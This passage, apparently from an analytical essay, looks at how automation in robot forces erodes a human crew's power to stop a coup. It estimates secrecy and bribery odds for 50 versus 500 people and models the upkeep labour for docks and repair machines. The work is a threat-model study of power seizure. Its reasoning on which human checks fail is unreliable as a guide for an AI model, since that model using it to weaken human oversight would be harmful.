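| Robots stopped per person refusing | 2 | 20 | 3 |

Docks mainly make human visits less frequent, which takes away much of the crew's power to stop a short coup. In a three-day coup, less frequent visits give each person only slightly more leverage than before and the whole group far less. If visits became shorter instead, each person would have ten times as much leverage as before, and the whole group could still stop the force in two days. The crew would also keep its power to stop a short coup if the robots still needed a person to reload their guns every two days.

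The plotter can also keep a secret among 50 people, bribe them or replace them more easily than he could 500. If each had a 1 per cent chance of reporting him, he would have a 61 per cent chance of keeping the secret among 50 and less than 1 per cent among 500. A million dollars in bribes would give each person $20,000 instead of $2,000. He could also train 50 loyal replacements more easily, unless automation had taken over the simple work and left only the difficult repairs. In that case the remaining crew would probably be his best technicians, and he would have trouble finding others like them.

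### Who repairs the repair machines

Support machines need support too. A dock has hinges and a filter, and a recovery robot has motors and batteries. If people have to maintain these machines, and also the machines that help them do so, the need for labour may seem endless.

The usual reply is that the extra work shrinks at each step. Suppose machines do 90 per cent of all support work, and each hour they work creates six minutes of new work on the machines themselves. Machines do 5,400 of the original 6,000 hours, which creates 540 more. They do 90 per cent of those too, which creates another 49, then four, and so on. The total is about 6,593 hours, and people do a tenth of it, so the extra work raises the crew from 50 to 55.

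This reply depends on how much upkeep the machines need. If the original work takes H hours and each hour of machine work creates s hours of upkeep, the total is H ÷ (1 − 0.9s) hours.

| Upkeep per hour of machine work | Total hours a day | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6,000 | 50 |
| 6 minutes | 6,593 | 55 |
| 30 minutes | 10,909 | 91 |
| 1 hour | 60,000 | 500 |

If a machine needs an hour of upkeep for each hour of work it replaces, it saves no labour, and if it needs more, it takes more people than before. Lesin's complaint about launching drones from ground robots would fit such a machine. A dock needs much less upkeep. If it saves a five-minute battery change 16 times a day and its yearly service takes 16 person-hours, it needs about two minutes of upkeep for each hour of work it saves, not counting breakdowns.

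The remaining work may take few hours but require rare skills. One engineer might spend four hours a day repairing the machines that repair other machines, and nobody else may know how to do it. But if she stopped work, the fighting robots would not be affected for a long time. If each repair machine ran for a month between services, only a tenth of them would have stopped after three days, and the robots they had just repaired would still be working. She could therefore do little to stop a coup, but a ruler who wanted to live without human help, as Forethought assumes he could, would eventually need a machine to do her job too.
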